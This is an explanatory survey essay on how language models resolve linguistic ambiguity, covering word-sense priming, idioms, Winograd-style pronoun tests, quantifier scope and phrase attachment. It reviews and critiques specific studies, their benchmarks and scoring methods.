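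Whether over-priming is a mistake depends on whether the earlier sentence is relevant. A repeated word usually keeps its sense within a conversation. If a colleague has been talking about a post in an accountancy firm and asks whether the post is still open, she means the job, but if she next asks whether the post has arrived, she means the mail. An ambiguous word in an unrelated list has no correct sense, so a strong influence from an earlier sentence shows only that the model is treating that sentence as evidence when it isn't.

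A large context effect is therefore good only when the context bears on the sentence being interpreted. A model that changed its reading of a word after any earlier use of it would do very well on tests where the context is always relevant, but badly on a long document that uses "post" in both senses. The priming experiments don't show how often models make this mistake, because their test words came without a sentence that could override the earlier sense.

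Other research finds that repetition affects models differently from people. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are at least as susceptible as people to priming by words and their meanings. In *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), 40 people sorted words into living and non-living things. They always benefited from having seen a word before, though the gain in speed shrank as more words came in between. Some instruction-tuned models did worse after repetition.

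### Idioms

"Kick the bucket" usually means to die, but it can also be meant literally. In older tests, models could often recognize the literal use by its form, because idioms tend to lose their figurative meaning when their wording or grammar changes. For example, "The bucket was kicked by him" is almost certainly about a bucket. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) removed this clue by keeping the form of each idiom the same in literal and figurative sentences. Models had to label each use as literal or figurative. The test covers 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences, and half of the sentences are literal.

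The best of the 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled 88% of the sentences correctly. Mi and colleagues also measured how often a model labelled every sentence containing a given idiom correctly. Llama 3.1 405B did so for 60% of idioms and GPT-4o for 49%. They concluded that models don't use context effectively, which seems too strong. With about five sentences per idiom, a model that labels each sentence correctly 88% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, would get all five right for 0.88⁵ = 53% of idioms. So a score of 60% is about what one would expect from a model that is usually right, and isn't by itself evidence that the model ignores context.

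The problem is clearer in the weaker models, which favour the figurative reading. Llama 2 70B got all the figurative sentences right for 93% of idioms, but all the literal ones right for only 25%. For Llama 3.1 405B the two figures were 79% and 80%, so the bias had gone. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures models' default reading by asking them what an idiom means without context. Models that leaned more towards the figurative meaning generally did better on figurative uses, while Mixtral, which had almost no preference, did best on literal ones.

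Mi and colleagues' test also has a flaw that could inflate the models' scores. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28. A model could partly tell them apart by length or style without working out what the idiom means. Four linguistically trained annotators confirmed only that the literal sentences were literal, which doesn't remove this clue.

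*Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping group, found better results with newer open models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.87 on the same test, where a perfect score is 1 and always giving the same answer would score about 0.33. Further training in step-by-step reasoning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.80 to 0.86 but slightly lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter model.

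Phelps and colleagues then read samples of the reasoning. Of 15 answers marked wrong from each of the three largest reasoning models, they judged six or seven to be valid, because the official label was mistaken or the sentence could be read either way. The samples are small, but they suggest that the scores understate what these models can do. The larger models could usually define the idiom accurately even when their answer was wrong, so their remaining mistakes came mostly from applying the definition to the sentence. The smallest models often couldn't say what the idiom meant, so context couldn't help them choose that meaning.

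## Pronouns with more than one possible referent

Linguists call the task of working out what a pronoun refers to "coreference resolution". The possible referents of "she" or "it" are different in every text, so a dictionary can't list them as it lists the senses of "post". Grammar often rules out most candidates, since "she" can't refer to Gary, so researchers test models on sentences where both candidates fit the grammar and only the meaning shows which is right.

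### The Winograd schema

The best-known sentences of this kind go back to an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. No rule of grammar explains the change. The reader has to know that fearing violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that advocating violence is a reason to be refused one.

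In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of machine understanding and named them Winograd schemas. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the two sentences may differ only in a word or two, people must find both natural and easy, and shallow cues must not give the answer away. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic fails the test because pills can't be pregnant. A pair about a racecar and a school bus where "it" was going fast also fails, because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together.

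Levesque's most famous pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", with "small" as the alternative last word. Something fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small, so "it" is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. A program that always picks the nearer noun will be right about "small" and wrong about "large", and so will score 50% over the pair. In a test made up of complete pairs, accuracy therefore gives the context effect directly:

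context effect = P(trophy | "large") − P(trophy | "small") = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 50% means a context effect of 0, and 90% means 0.8. However, the context here is only one word in the same sentence, plus whatever the model has learned about trophies and suitcases.

### From chance to 90%

The only competition, held in 2016, tested six systems on 60 pronoun problems from literature and similar sources. The best scored 58%. In May 2019, a pre-trained language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences after further training, and by November another had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%.

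Some of this success came from flaws in the sentences. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 can be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a word more often associated with roofs than with trees. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, measured the problem by removing parts of the sentences. RoBERTa, after training on tens of thousands of similar problems, scored 89.7% on the full sentences. It still scored 64.9% when given only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and the two possible referents, such as the trophy and the suitcase. Without shortcuts, it would have scored about 50%, the result expected from guessing.

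Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered the score from 89.7% to 79.4%. The model must have got exactly one sentence right in practically all the remaining pairs, because its ordinary score would have been lower than 89.7% if it had got both wrong in many of them. Since the correct referent differs between the two sentences, the model chose the same referent for both in about a fifth of the pairs, despite the changed word.

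Elazar and colleagues thought the extra training explained most of the progress, because BERT, RoBERTa and a third model of the same family performed at chance without it. That conclusion hasn't held up for larger models. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, does far better than chance without special training on schemas.

### WinoGrande

Winograd schemas are hard to write. The researcher who wrote most of them managed about three an hour. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, wanted a much larger set with fewer shortcuts, so they paid online workers to write pairs of sentences and had other workers check them. About 53,000 sentences passed the check.

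Sakaguchi and colleagues then filtered the sentences automatically. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets to guess the answer from those numbers alone. A sentence became a candidate for removal if the classifiers that hadn't trained on it were right at least 75% of the time. The researchers repeated this until few such sentences remained. The filter removed, for example, a sentence about a monkey who loved the balls and ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can match them without understanding the sentence. The filter left 12,282 sentences, and the researchers released most of the others as training material, for a total of about 44,000. People scored 94%, and the best model of the time scored 79.1%.

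The filter reduced the shortcuts. When Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa only part of each WinoGrande sentence, it scored 53%. But the quality of the sentences fell, and Kocijan and colleagues say that many don't meet Levesque's conditions. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) threw out 82 of the 1,267 sentences they examined because of faults such as bad grammar.

Gevers and colleagues also checked how many test sentences had leaked into training data. One large public collection of training text contains 58% of the original Winograd sentences, but only 22 of the 1,267 from WinoGrande. To see whether models depend on the original wording, the researchers paraphrased each sentence so that the missing name came at the end. Every model did worse on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences.

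Memorisation and shallow tricks may not explain the whole drop, because the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues inserted each candidate and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. In the paraphrases nothing followed the candidate, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves, and a candidate can be more probable because it is a more common word. But the scoring changed in the same way for both sets, and the drop was almost three times as large for the sentences that had leaked. I expect familiarity with the original wording explains much of that difference, although a sample of 100 is small.

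Published scores also depend heavily on the procedure. Gevers and colleagues quote 87.5% for GPT-4, which had a few worked examples in its prompt, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. When they ran Gemma 2 27B themselves, it scored 66%. This gap of almost 18 points is larger than most of the differences between models that people use the test to measure.

### Newer models on real sentences

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) tests pronoun interpretation on 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they", rather than on sentences written as puzzles. The task is to decide whether the pronoun refers to a group, to anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one particular person. In one comment, the writer complains of "seeing them post on social media but not reply to their personal email". The comment alone doesn't show whether "them" is a band or one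 person, but the writer had earlier mentioned "an artist".

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 chose the right category 94.5% of the time. The majority vote of the human participants was right 86.2% of the time, and the best of the 73 participants scored 95.7%. Both top scores are slightly inflated, since Kimi K3 was the best of more than 40 set-ups and the best participant judged only 48 comments.

The gap between the model and the majority may also overstate their difference in reading ability. Participants had to learn Hartmann's three categories from a short explanation and ten examples, so someone could understand a comment perfectly and still pick the wrong label. Hartmann also left out comments that remained ambiguous in context. When context settles what a pronoun refers to, though, the best current models look about as reliable as a careful person.

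### Verbs that suggest a cause

Most people take "she" to be Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she…", but Mary in "Sally feared Mary because she…". Psychologists call this implicit causality, meaning that the verb suggests which of the two people caused the event. The rest of the sentence can overturn this default reading. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was easily startled", "she" refers to Mary.

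Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Vicuna 32 sentence beginnings to complete, such as "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because". Because the two people differ in gender, "he" or "she" in the completion shows which person the model is referring to. ChatGPT referred to the object (Anna) 95% of the time after verbs like "feared" and 0% of the time after verbs like "scared". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. The context effects are therefore 0.95 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for Vicuna, close to the maximum of 1.

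Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested language models on both choosing a pronoun and interpreting an ambiguous one. Each item mentioned two people of the same gender, as in "John infuriated Bill." or "John praised Bill." In the interpretation task, the next word was "He", which could refer to either person. The study used 271 verbs and four models, with four ways of prompting them.

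The results were much weaker. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to people when asked whether the next sentence would begin with the subject, or whether "he" was the subject. Its answers differed between the two kinds of verb by 19 points without the pronoun and 9 points with it, compared with 47 and 29 points for people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o showed the effect with only one of the four ways of asking, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes showed the reverse.

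The word "because" probably explains part of the contrast with ChatGPT's near-perfect score. A writer has to give a cause after "because", while after a full stop the story can just as well continue with what happened next. But the verb still affected people much more, even though their stories had no "because" either.

### Pronouns that stay ambiguous

Sometimes neither the verb nor anything else makes clear who a pronoun refers to. Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023) built *AmbiCoref*, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence has a clear referent and the other doesn't. They generated more than 96,000 sentences by filling templates with names and with verbs from a database that groups verbs by meaning. The table gives an example of each type and the share of people who chose the intended referent in the clear version, counting both those who were sure and those who thought it likely.

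| Clear | Ambiguous | Intended referent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian. | Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian. | 83% |
| The aunt told Sarah that the daughter met with her. | The aunt told Sarah that the daughter liked her. | 92% |
| Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize. | Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon. | 86% |
| Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one. | Daniel baked the boy a cake before he had lunch. | 68% |

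For the ambiguous versions, most people either picked a name without much confidence or called the pronoun ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues then ran five coreference systems, programs that group names and pronouns referring to the same thing. They compared each system's answers on the clear and ambiguous sentences by calculating what share would have to change for the two patterns to match. This share was between 0.6% and 4% for four systems and 11.7% for the fifth, which used a relative of BERT and often just switched to the other name.

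All five systems predate 2025 and today's chatbots. They had no way to express doubt because their training data gave one answer for each pronoun. An unchanged answer could therefore be a reasonable default, and the failure is that the output doesn't distinguish a guess from a clear case.

Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Correct-Detect* with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models chose from the same five answers as people, ranging from "definitely" one name to "definitely" the other, with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle. On clear sentences, GPT-4o favored the intended name 79.5% of the time, people 76.8% and Llama 43.1%. On ambiguous sentences, people's answers moved strongly towards the middle, while GPT-4o chose "mostly ambiguous" slightly more often than on clear sentences and Llama's answers hardly changed.

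Shore and colleagues also compared how often three answers to the same sentence agreed. Agreement was 12 points lower for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones among people, and 2 or 3 points lower for the models. This comparison is less informative because the human answers came from three different people, while the model answers came from three runs of one model. One person asked three times might be as consistent as a model.

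More worryingly, GPT-4o did worse on clear sentences about women than on those about men, though gender should be irrelevant when both names have the same one. Counting only confident correct answers, it got 52% right when the sentences were about men and 35% when they were about women. People got 53% and 49%.

### When "it" could be the whole train

A pronoun can also refer to a combination that the text never names. In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. Experiments found that people tend to interpret "it" as the train. If the engineer had instead detached the engine from the boxcar, "it" could not be the train, because the two would no longer form one.

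Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, tested next-word prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models handled simple cases well, preferring "it" after "the dish" and "them" after "the dishes". Like people, they were also more likely to continue with "they" after a mention of a waiter and a waitress than after a mention of a waiter and a customer, who have less in common.

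In the train sentences, people use "it" more after "attached" than after "detached", but Qwen did the opposite, giving "it" a probability of 0.36 after "attached" and 0.51 after "detached". (The published figures for the other two models are identical to their figures for the dish sentences, which looks like a copying error.) When the sentence continued with "sent the", however, Qwen gave the word for the combined object a probability of 0.19 after "attached" and 0.05 after "detached". So its predictions did reflect that attaching the two made a train, even though its choice of pronoun didn't.

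Dang and colleagues then asked Qwen and Aya about "it" in four ways. When asked to list every possible referent, Aya named only one of the two parts, and Qwen named both about half the time. Both models rarely mentioned the train. When given a list to choose from, both usually chose the first object and almost never chose "any of the above". When asked whether "it" could refer to the train, they said yes about 60% of the time, but Aya said yes about as often when the engineer had detached the engine. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both said yes every time, and they correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of the simple sentences.

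The models could therefore recognise the ambiguity, but they seldom mentioned it unless asked about it. It is unclear how much people differ from the models, since Dang and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and a person asked what "it" refers to would often name one thing too. The models are also small, and larger ones may well do better. But a user who asks a model to summarise the engineer's report is unlikely to ask whether "it" was ambiguous, and the model will probably say only that the engineer sent the engine.

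## Sentences with "every", "a" and other quantifiers

"A child climbed every tree" can mean that one child climbed all the trees or that different children climbed different ones. "Every" and "a" are quantifiers, words that indicate how many things a statement covers, and the two readings differ in which quantifier governs the other.

### The two readings in logic

Logicians write ∃ for "there is at least one", ∀ for "for every", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". The two readings are:

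surface scope: ∃x [child(x) ∧ ∀y (tree(y) → climbed(x, y))]

inverse scope: ∀y [tree(y) → ∃x (child(x) ∧ climbed(x, y))]

The first formula means that there is a child *x* who climbed every tree *y*. The second means that for every tree there is a child who climbed it. Surface scope follows the order of the words, and inverse scope reverses it.

Suppose a playground has three trees, and Ana climbs the oak, Ben the elm and Cleo the ash. The inverse reading is then true and the surface reading false. The surface reading cannot be true while the inverse reading is false, because if Ana climbs all three trees, every tree has a child who climbed it.

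The inverse reading of "Every child climbed a tree" is the more demanding one because it requires all the children to have climbed the same tree. If they all climb the oak in a story, the sentence is true on both readings, so a person or model that accepts it may be using either one. To tell which, a researcher has to ask about something on which the readings differ, such as whether there was more than one tree.

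World knowledge often decides between the readings. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, compare "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event". The quantifiers come in the same order, but people assume that the attendees ate different Big Macs and attended the same event. A handbook chapter, *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, gives the example "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO". Word order favours one person who speaks all six languages, but readers who know how rare such people are may assume instead that different people speak different languages. The choice also matters when software turns instructions into formal rules. In an example from *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), rovers may each have to avoid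 a different hazardous area or all avoid the same one.

### Do models prefer the same reading as people?

Kamath and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on almost 1,000 sentences. Some sentences paired quantifiers like "every" and "a", while others combined a quantifier with "not" ("I didn't pass all of my exams") or with an adverb ("I generally spar with two boxers").

Their first experiment tested which reading a model prefers. The researchers took sentences from the logic puzzles in a law school admission test and wrote two statements for each sentence, one per reading. They showed these to two groups of 38 people, rewording items after the first round and dropping any with less than 75% agreement after the second, which left 153 sentences. People preferred the surface reading for 112 of them and the inverse reading for 41.

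One of the sentences is "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table". Option A was that the six chairs are all around the same table, and option B was that they aren't. The researchers asked chat models which option was more likely. For the other models, they checked whether "A" or "B" followed an unfinished sentence ending in "option". Each item appeared twice, with the options swapped, and the score was the share of answers that matched the one most people chose. As a control, the researchers also removed the sentence about the chairs and left only the options.

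The table gives the results for people and for four versions of Llama 2.

| | All sentences | Surface reading preferred | Inverse reading preferred | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 89% | 91% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 54% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 72% | 74% | 67% | 67% |

The best models scored over 90%, about as well as the 68 new participants who provided the human baseline. Always choosing the surface reading would score 73% (112 of 153), slightly more than either 13B model. But those two models got about two thirds of the inverse sentences right, so they weren't just following word order.

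The control shows how much of a score can come from the options alone. Llama 2 7B did better without the sentence than with it, and for Llama 2 13B Chat the sentence added only 5 points. A model can often guess which statement describes the more ordinary situation, which takes world knowledge but doesn't involve interpreting the sentence. A model's score is therefore evidence of interpretation only to the extent that it exceeds the same model's score on the options alone. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger set of 837 sentences, with a more even mix of quantifiers.

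The second experiment tested whether a model has both readings available. After "Bachi usually meets two professors", the follow-up "He likes those two professors" fits only if Bachi meets the same two each time, while "It's a different pair each time" fits only if the professors vary. A model with only one reading available should treat one of these follow-ups as out of place. Kamath and colleagues used 29 sentences of this kind, and later 110, and compared how models treated the follow-ups with human judgments. Several models were sensitive to the ambiguity in much the same way as people.

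Both experiments mostly test default readings. The prompt in the first one includes an instruction to decide from the statement alone, "with no further context". The cues that favour one reading are in the sentence itself, as with the Big Macs.

### Writing the reading as a formula

Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, asked models to translate sentences into logic. Programs use such translations to carry out requests, such as changing a calendar or moving a robot. The researchers generated sentences from templates for five kinds of ambiguity. Two of these concern scope, one with "every" first ("every cow saw a dog") and the other with "a" first ("a cow saw every dog").

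The prompt showed how to translate each part of such a sentence but contained no examples of the ambiguous type, so a model had to combine the parts itself and, ideally, recognize that they combine in two ways. The researchers tested seven models on 200 sentences of each type. GPT-3.5 was the strongest on scope, and for "every cow saw a dog" it produced the surface formula almost every time. No model ever had both correct formulas among its five most likely outputs for either kind of scope sentence, and those five were mostly variations on one formula.

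Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also measured how strongly a model preferred one formula when given both. They scored each formula by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its tokens, then divided by the sum of the two scores:

P(formula 1) = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

If the lowest probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the first formula gets 0.75. Codegen-16B, a model trained on code and ordinary text, gave the same extreme value to nearly all scope sentences of a given type.

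Three people judged each of 80 sentences, 20 for each of four kinds of ambiguity, and all three agreed on only 42. For scope, they leaned towards the surface reading whichever quantifier came first, and so did the models. But people's confidence varied with the words in the sentence, while Codegen-16B's hardly changed. With three judges per sentence, some of the human variation must be chance. The model had roughly the right default but applied it to every sentence of the type. One sign that it registered the other reading was that, when it wrote a scope formula, its confidence dropped at the opening quantifiers, where the formulas for the two readings diverge.

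Kamath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about whether models register both readings, and they suggest that the different methods may explain the disagreement. That seems right, because writing a formula takes more than understanding the sentence. Llama-13B never produced a correct formula for any of the five kinds of ambiguity, so its failure to produce two formulas is little evidence of how it reads ambiguous sentences.

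The results changed when the prompt contained examples of both readings. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each model ten translated sentences of the same type as the test sentence and varied how many used each formula, from none to all ten. On scope sentences such as "every cow saw a dog", Codegen-2B's output followed the mix almost perfectly. If three of the ten examples used one formula, the model used it for about 30% of the test sentences. Every model except Llama-13B was off by an average of about 10 percentage points per formula. Even Llama-13B, when given the two formulas to compare, assigned them probabilities close to the mix.

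So examples can easily shift a model's default scope reading, but this is still some way from using context to understand a sentence. The examples show the model how often to use each formula, and they contain no information about how many dogs these particular cows saw. A model that follows a mix of five examples of each reading is right to be undecided, but it has no reason to choose different readings for different sentences. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that they provided no conversational context, which people normally use.

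### English, Chinese and language learners

Many linguists hold that the Chinese counterpart of "Every child climbed a tree" has only the surface reading, although some experiments suggest that Chinese speakers can also get the inverse reading. Fang, Li and Cong (2025) used this difference between Chinese and English to compare models with people in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*. They wrote 60 sentences in each language, half starting with "every" and half with "a", and two stories for each sentence, one supporting each reading. They measured the sentence's surprisal after each story in seven small models, including GPT-2, BERT and two versions of Llama with 7 billion parameters. They took each model to prefer the reading whose story gave the lower surprisal.

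The human data came from Fang's earlier study of native speakers of each language and people learning one of them as a second language. Participants rated how acceptable each sentence was after its story. They preferred surface scope for both word orders and found inverse scope more acceptable in English than in Chinese.

For "Every child climbed a tree" in English, six of the seven models, like people, preferred the surface story. For "A child climbed every tree", four models significantly preferred the inverse story and the other three showed no clear preference. In the English Llama, for example, surprisal was lower after the inverse story (4.0) than after the surface one (4.4).

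Fang and colleagues found this reversal unexpected, but a simpler preference could produce both results. The surface reading of the first sentence and the inverse reading of the second describe the same scene, in which several children climb several trees. If models assign a higher probability to any sentence about children climbing trees when it follows that scene, they will seem to prefer surface scope for one sentence and inverse scope for the other without interpreting either. Wording may also matter, because the story written for the surface reading of "Every child climbed a tree" contains "every child climbed to the top of the tree", which makes the test sentence easier to predict.

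The comparison between languages has a similar problem. Fang and colleagues conclude that only the BERT models resembled people in finding inverse scope more likely in English than in Chinese. For the "every" sentences, the smaller BERT's surprisal after the inverse story was 1.8 in English and 3.7 in Chinese. But its surprisal after the surface story was also higher in Chinese (1.6 and 3.7), so the model, which learned mainly from English, found the Chinese text harder to predict after either story. Comparing the two stories within each language is fairer. On that measure, the larger BERT preferred the surface story in English and the inverse story in Chinese, the opposite of what people do.

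DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, came closer to the human pattern when the researchers asked it how probable each sentence was. It favoured surface scope in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and just over 73% of the English ones. This was a side test with a single prompt, and the probability a model states may differ from the one it computes. *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026), a later version of the study, also had models take on the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker, which affected their behaviour.

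The small models' results most resembled those of native English speakers and of English speakers learning Chinese. Fang and colleagues suspect that this reflects the amount of English in the training data. The evidence on human learners isn't settled either. The learners in Fang's study mostly acquired the readings of their new language, whereas *The effect of real-world knowledge on the L2 acquisition of English* (2026) refers to repeated findings that Mandarin speakers don't get the inverse reading of such sentences in English. For native speakers, *Scope Interpretation* (He and Fang, 2025) confirms that inverse scope is harder to get in Chinese than in English.

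### Does an earlier sentence change the reading?

Context can clearly affect how people interpret sentences with quantifiers. *Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026) describes studies in which children aged four to six saw two of three horses jump over a fence and then heard "Every horse didn't jump over the fence". The sentence is true on the inverse reading, that not every horse jumped. The children typically accepted it less than 10% of the time, but they accepted it 50 to 60% of the time when they had first seen all the horses jump over a log.

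The explanation in *Plausibility guides interpretation* is that listeners assume speakers are telling the truth, and so favour the reading that is more likely to be true. Someone who has just watched three horses jump over a log will find it hard to believe that none of them could jump a fence, so "not every horse" is the better guess. This preference should grow with the difference P(some or all jumped) − P(none jumped).

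The same happens in ordinary conversation. In 2004, a caller to CNN complained to Michael Eisner, then head of Disney, that the animation studio in Florida had closed and "everything has moved to California". Eisner replied that "everything has not moved to California". By itself, his reply could mean that nothing had moved, but after the caller's remark it plainly means that some things stayed.

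No study appears to have measured how context affects a language model's interpretation of scope. Fang and colleagues changed the story before the sentence, but they measured how predictable the sentence was, and each story already made clear who had climbed what.

The nearest attempt is by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Language models (LMs) prefer ambiguous utterances following informative contexts*. They took 375 real sentences like "every show wasn't captivating", together with the text before them, and compared the probability GPT-2 gave each sentence with the probability it gave two clear alternatives, such as "no show was captivating" and "not every show was captivating". GPT-2 favoured the ambiguous wording more when the earlier text made it clearer, by the model's own estimate, whether a typical show was captivating. This result concerns when GPT-2 would use an ambiguous sentence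 rather than how it would interpret one. The model's estimates also did not correlate with people's estimates for the same texts. The published statistics can't be right as printed, since a *t* value of −1.21 is inconsistent with *p* < 0.001.

So the evidence that models match people on scope concerns only default readings and plausibility cues inside the sentence. A model could score over 90% on the law school sentences and still interpret Eisner's reply the same way regardless of what the caller had said.

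A researcher could easily test this by keeping Eisner's reply and changing the call. In one version the caller would complain that everything has moved, and in the other ask why the move hasn't started. The researcher would then ask the model whether anything has moved to California, and the difference between its answers would be the context effect. The main risk is that the model could answer from the caller's words alone. The researcher could detect this with Kamath and colleagues' control, by removing Eisner's reply and checking whether the model's answers stay the same.

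## Phrases that can attach in two places

In "The hunter killed the poacher with a rifle", the last phrase can attach to the verb "killed" or to the noun "poacher".

Relative clauses, which describe a noun and often begin with "who" or "that", create the same problem. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", the beard may belong to the man or to the son. Linguists call it low attachment when the clause describes the nearer noun, "the man", and high attachment when it describes the farther noun, "the son". The names refer to the nouns' positions in a tree diagram of the sentence.

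Without context, English speakers tend to assume that the hunter has the rifle and the man has the beard. They attach the phrase to the farther candidate in the first sentence and the nearer one in the second. Language models mostly share these defaults, often more strongly, so the tests below mainly measure whether anything can change a model's default reading.

### One poacher or two

Cai and colleagues wrote 32 sets of short stories like the one about the hunter. Each story had a version with one poacher and a version with two, and each version came with one of two questions, "Did the hunter use a rifle?" or "Did the dangerous poacher have a rifle?" The models could answer only "yes" or "no", and the researchers ran every item 1,000 times. They counted "yes" to the hunter question and "no" to the poacher question as attachment to the verb, and the opposite answers as attachment to the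 noun.

In Altmann and Steedman's burglar experiments, people read a phrase describing the safe more easily when the story contained two safes. This suggests that a second poacher should make attachment to the noun more common. ChatGPT (the version of 9 January 2023) attached the ambiguous phrase to the noun 6% of the time in both contexts. Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, did so 36% of the time when the context had one poacher and 37% when it had two.

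These averages don't show the large difference between the two questions. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, calculated from the published attachment rates.

| | Did the hunter use a rifle? | Did the poacher have a rifle? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | 9% |
| Vicuna | 97% | 72% |

A reader who has settled on one reading should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so the shares of "yes" answers should add up to about 100%. ChatGPT's add up to 106%, but Vicuna's add up to 169%. Vicuna's 37% is an average of 72% and 3%, so it doesn't mean that the model took the poacher to have the rifle in about a third of the stories. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models may have kept both readings, or may tend to say "yes". Two "yes" answers are also consistent with each other, since a hunter with a rifle can kill a poacher who also has one.

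ChatGPT's answers were coherent, but its test sentences all described the victim with an adjective, as in "the dangerous poacher". If only one of the two poachers is dangerous, the adjective is enough to identify the victim without "with a rifle", and people might well ignore the second poacher too. Cai and colleagues noticed this and removed the adjectives before testing Vicuna, but Vicuna's answers were unclear. Neither test is strong evidence that the model ignored the second poacher.

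Cai and colleagues also reran the analysis without the hunter story, because models might have been trained on examples from earlier papers. Vicuna then attached the phrase to the noun 36% of the time after one poacher and 38% after two. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036, compared with 0.061 before), while ChatGPT still showed no significant difference. But with 1,000 runs per item, a test can detect very small differences, and a two-point shift would hardly ever change the model's answer. The number of usable answers is also uncertain. The paper reports excluding 22.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 20.3% of Vicuna's, but it gives the same figures for a different experiment, which looks like a copying error.

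It is still odd that neither chatbot used the number of poachers to interpret the phrase in this test, because earlier text did affect them in other ways. In another of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the models completed pairs of sentence openings. If ChatGPT had just written a sentence of the form "gave the overall to his mechanic", it completed "The patient showed…" in the same form ("his hand to the nurse") 71% of the time, compared with 58% after the form "gave the mechanic a wrench". Vicuna's figures were 81% and 51%. In a third experiment, ChatGPT combined information from two sentences. After reading that Sharon had stepped on a piece of glass, it inferred that she had cut her foot 51% of the time if the next sentence said she called for help, and 26% of the time if the next sentence was about a lost watch.

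Duan and colleagues included the hunter stories in their 2024 benchmark, with people as well as 20 models. They replaced the two yes-or-no questions with one, "Who had a rifle, the hunter or the poacher?", which removes the problem of a model that says "yes" to everything. Their published examples still contain "dangerous", though. They also report only how similar each model's answers were to people's, and not how often anyone chose the poacher. The similarity score is

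score = 1 − ½ [KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)]

*P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer among people and in the model, *M* is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 1 when the shares are identical. In the column for this experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o both scored 77 out of 100, GPT-3.5 scored 76, and Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, scored 7. This column should be read with some caution because one table in the paper lists the experiment under syntax and another seems to list it under meaning.

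A model can get a high score while ignoring the context completely. Suppose that people chose the hunter 70% of the time after one poacher and 60% after two, while a model chose the hunter every time. With base-2 logarithms, the model would score 0.83 in the first context and 0.76 in the second, or about 0.80 on average. This is slightly better than the real scores of the best models, even though the context had no effect on the invented model's choices. The rerun therefore suggests that most of the larger models had roughly human defaults in 2024, but it doesn't show whether the second poacher affected their interpretations.

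A better test would follow the burglar story more closely. One poacher would carry a rifle and the other a knife, and the story would end with "The hunter killed the poacher with the rifle". The researcher would then ask what weapon the hunter used. A model that uses the context should attach the phrase to "the poacher" and answer that the story doesn't say. In a second version, with one unarmed poacher and a rifle by the hunter's door, it should answer "the rifle". People would have to take the same test, because the size of the human effect in such stories is unknown. The chatbots Cai and colleagues tested are also almost four years old, so their results are weak evidence of what models do in 2026.

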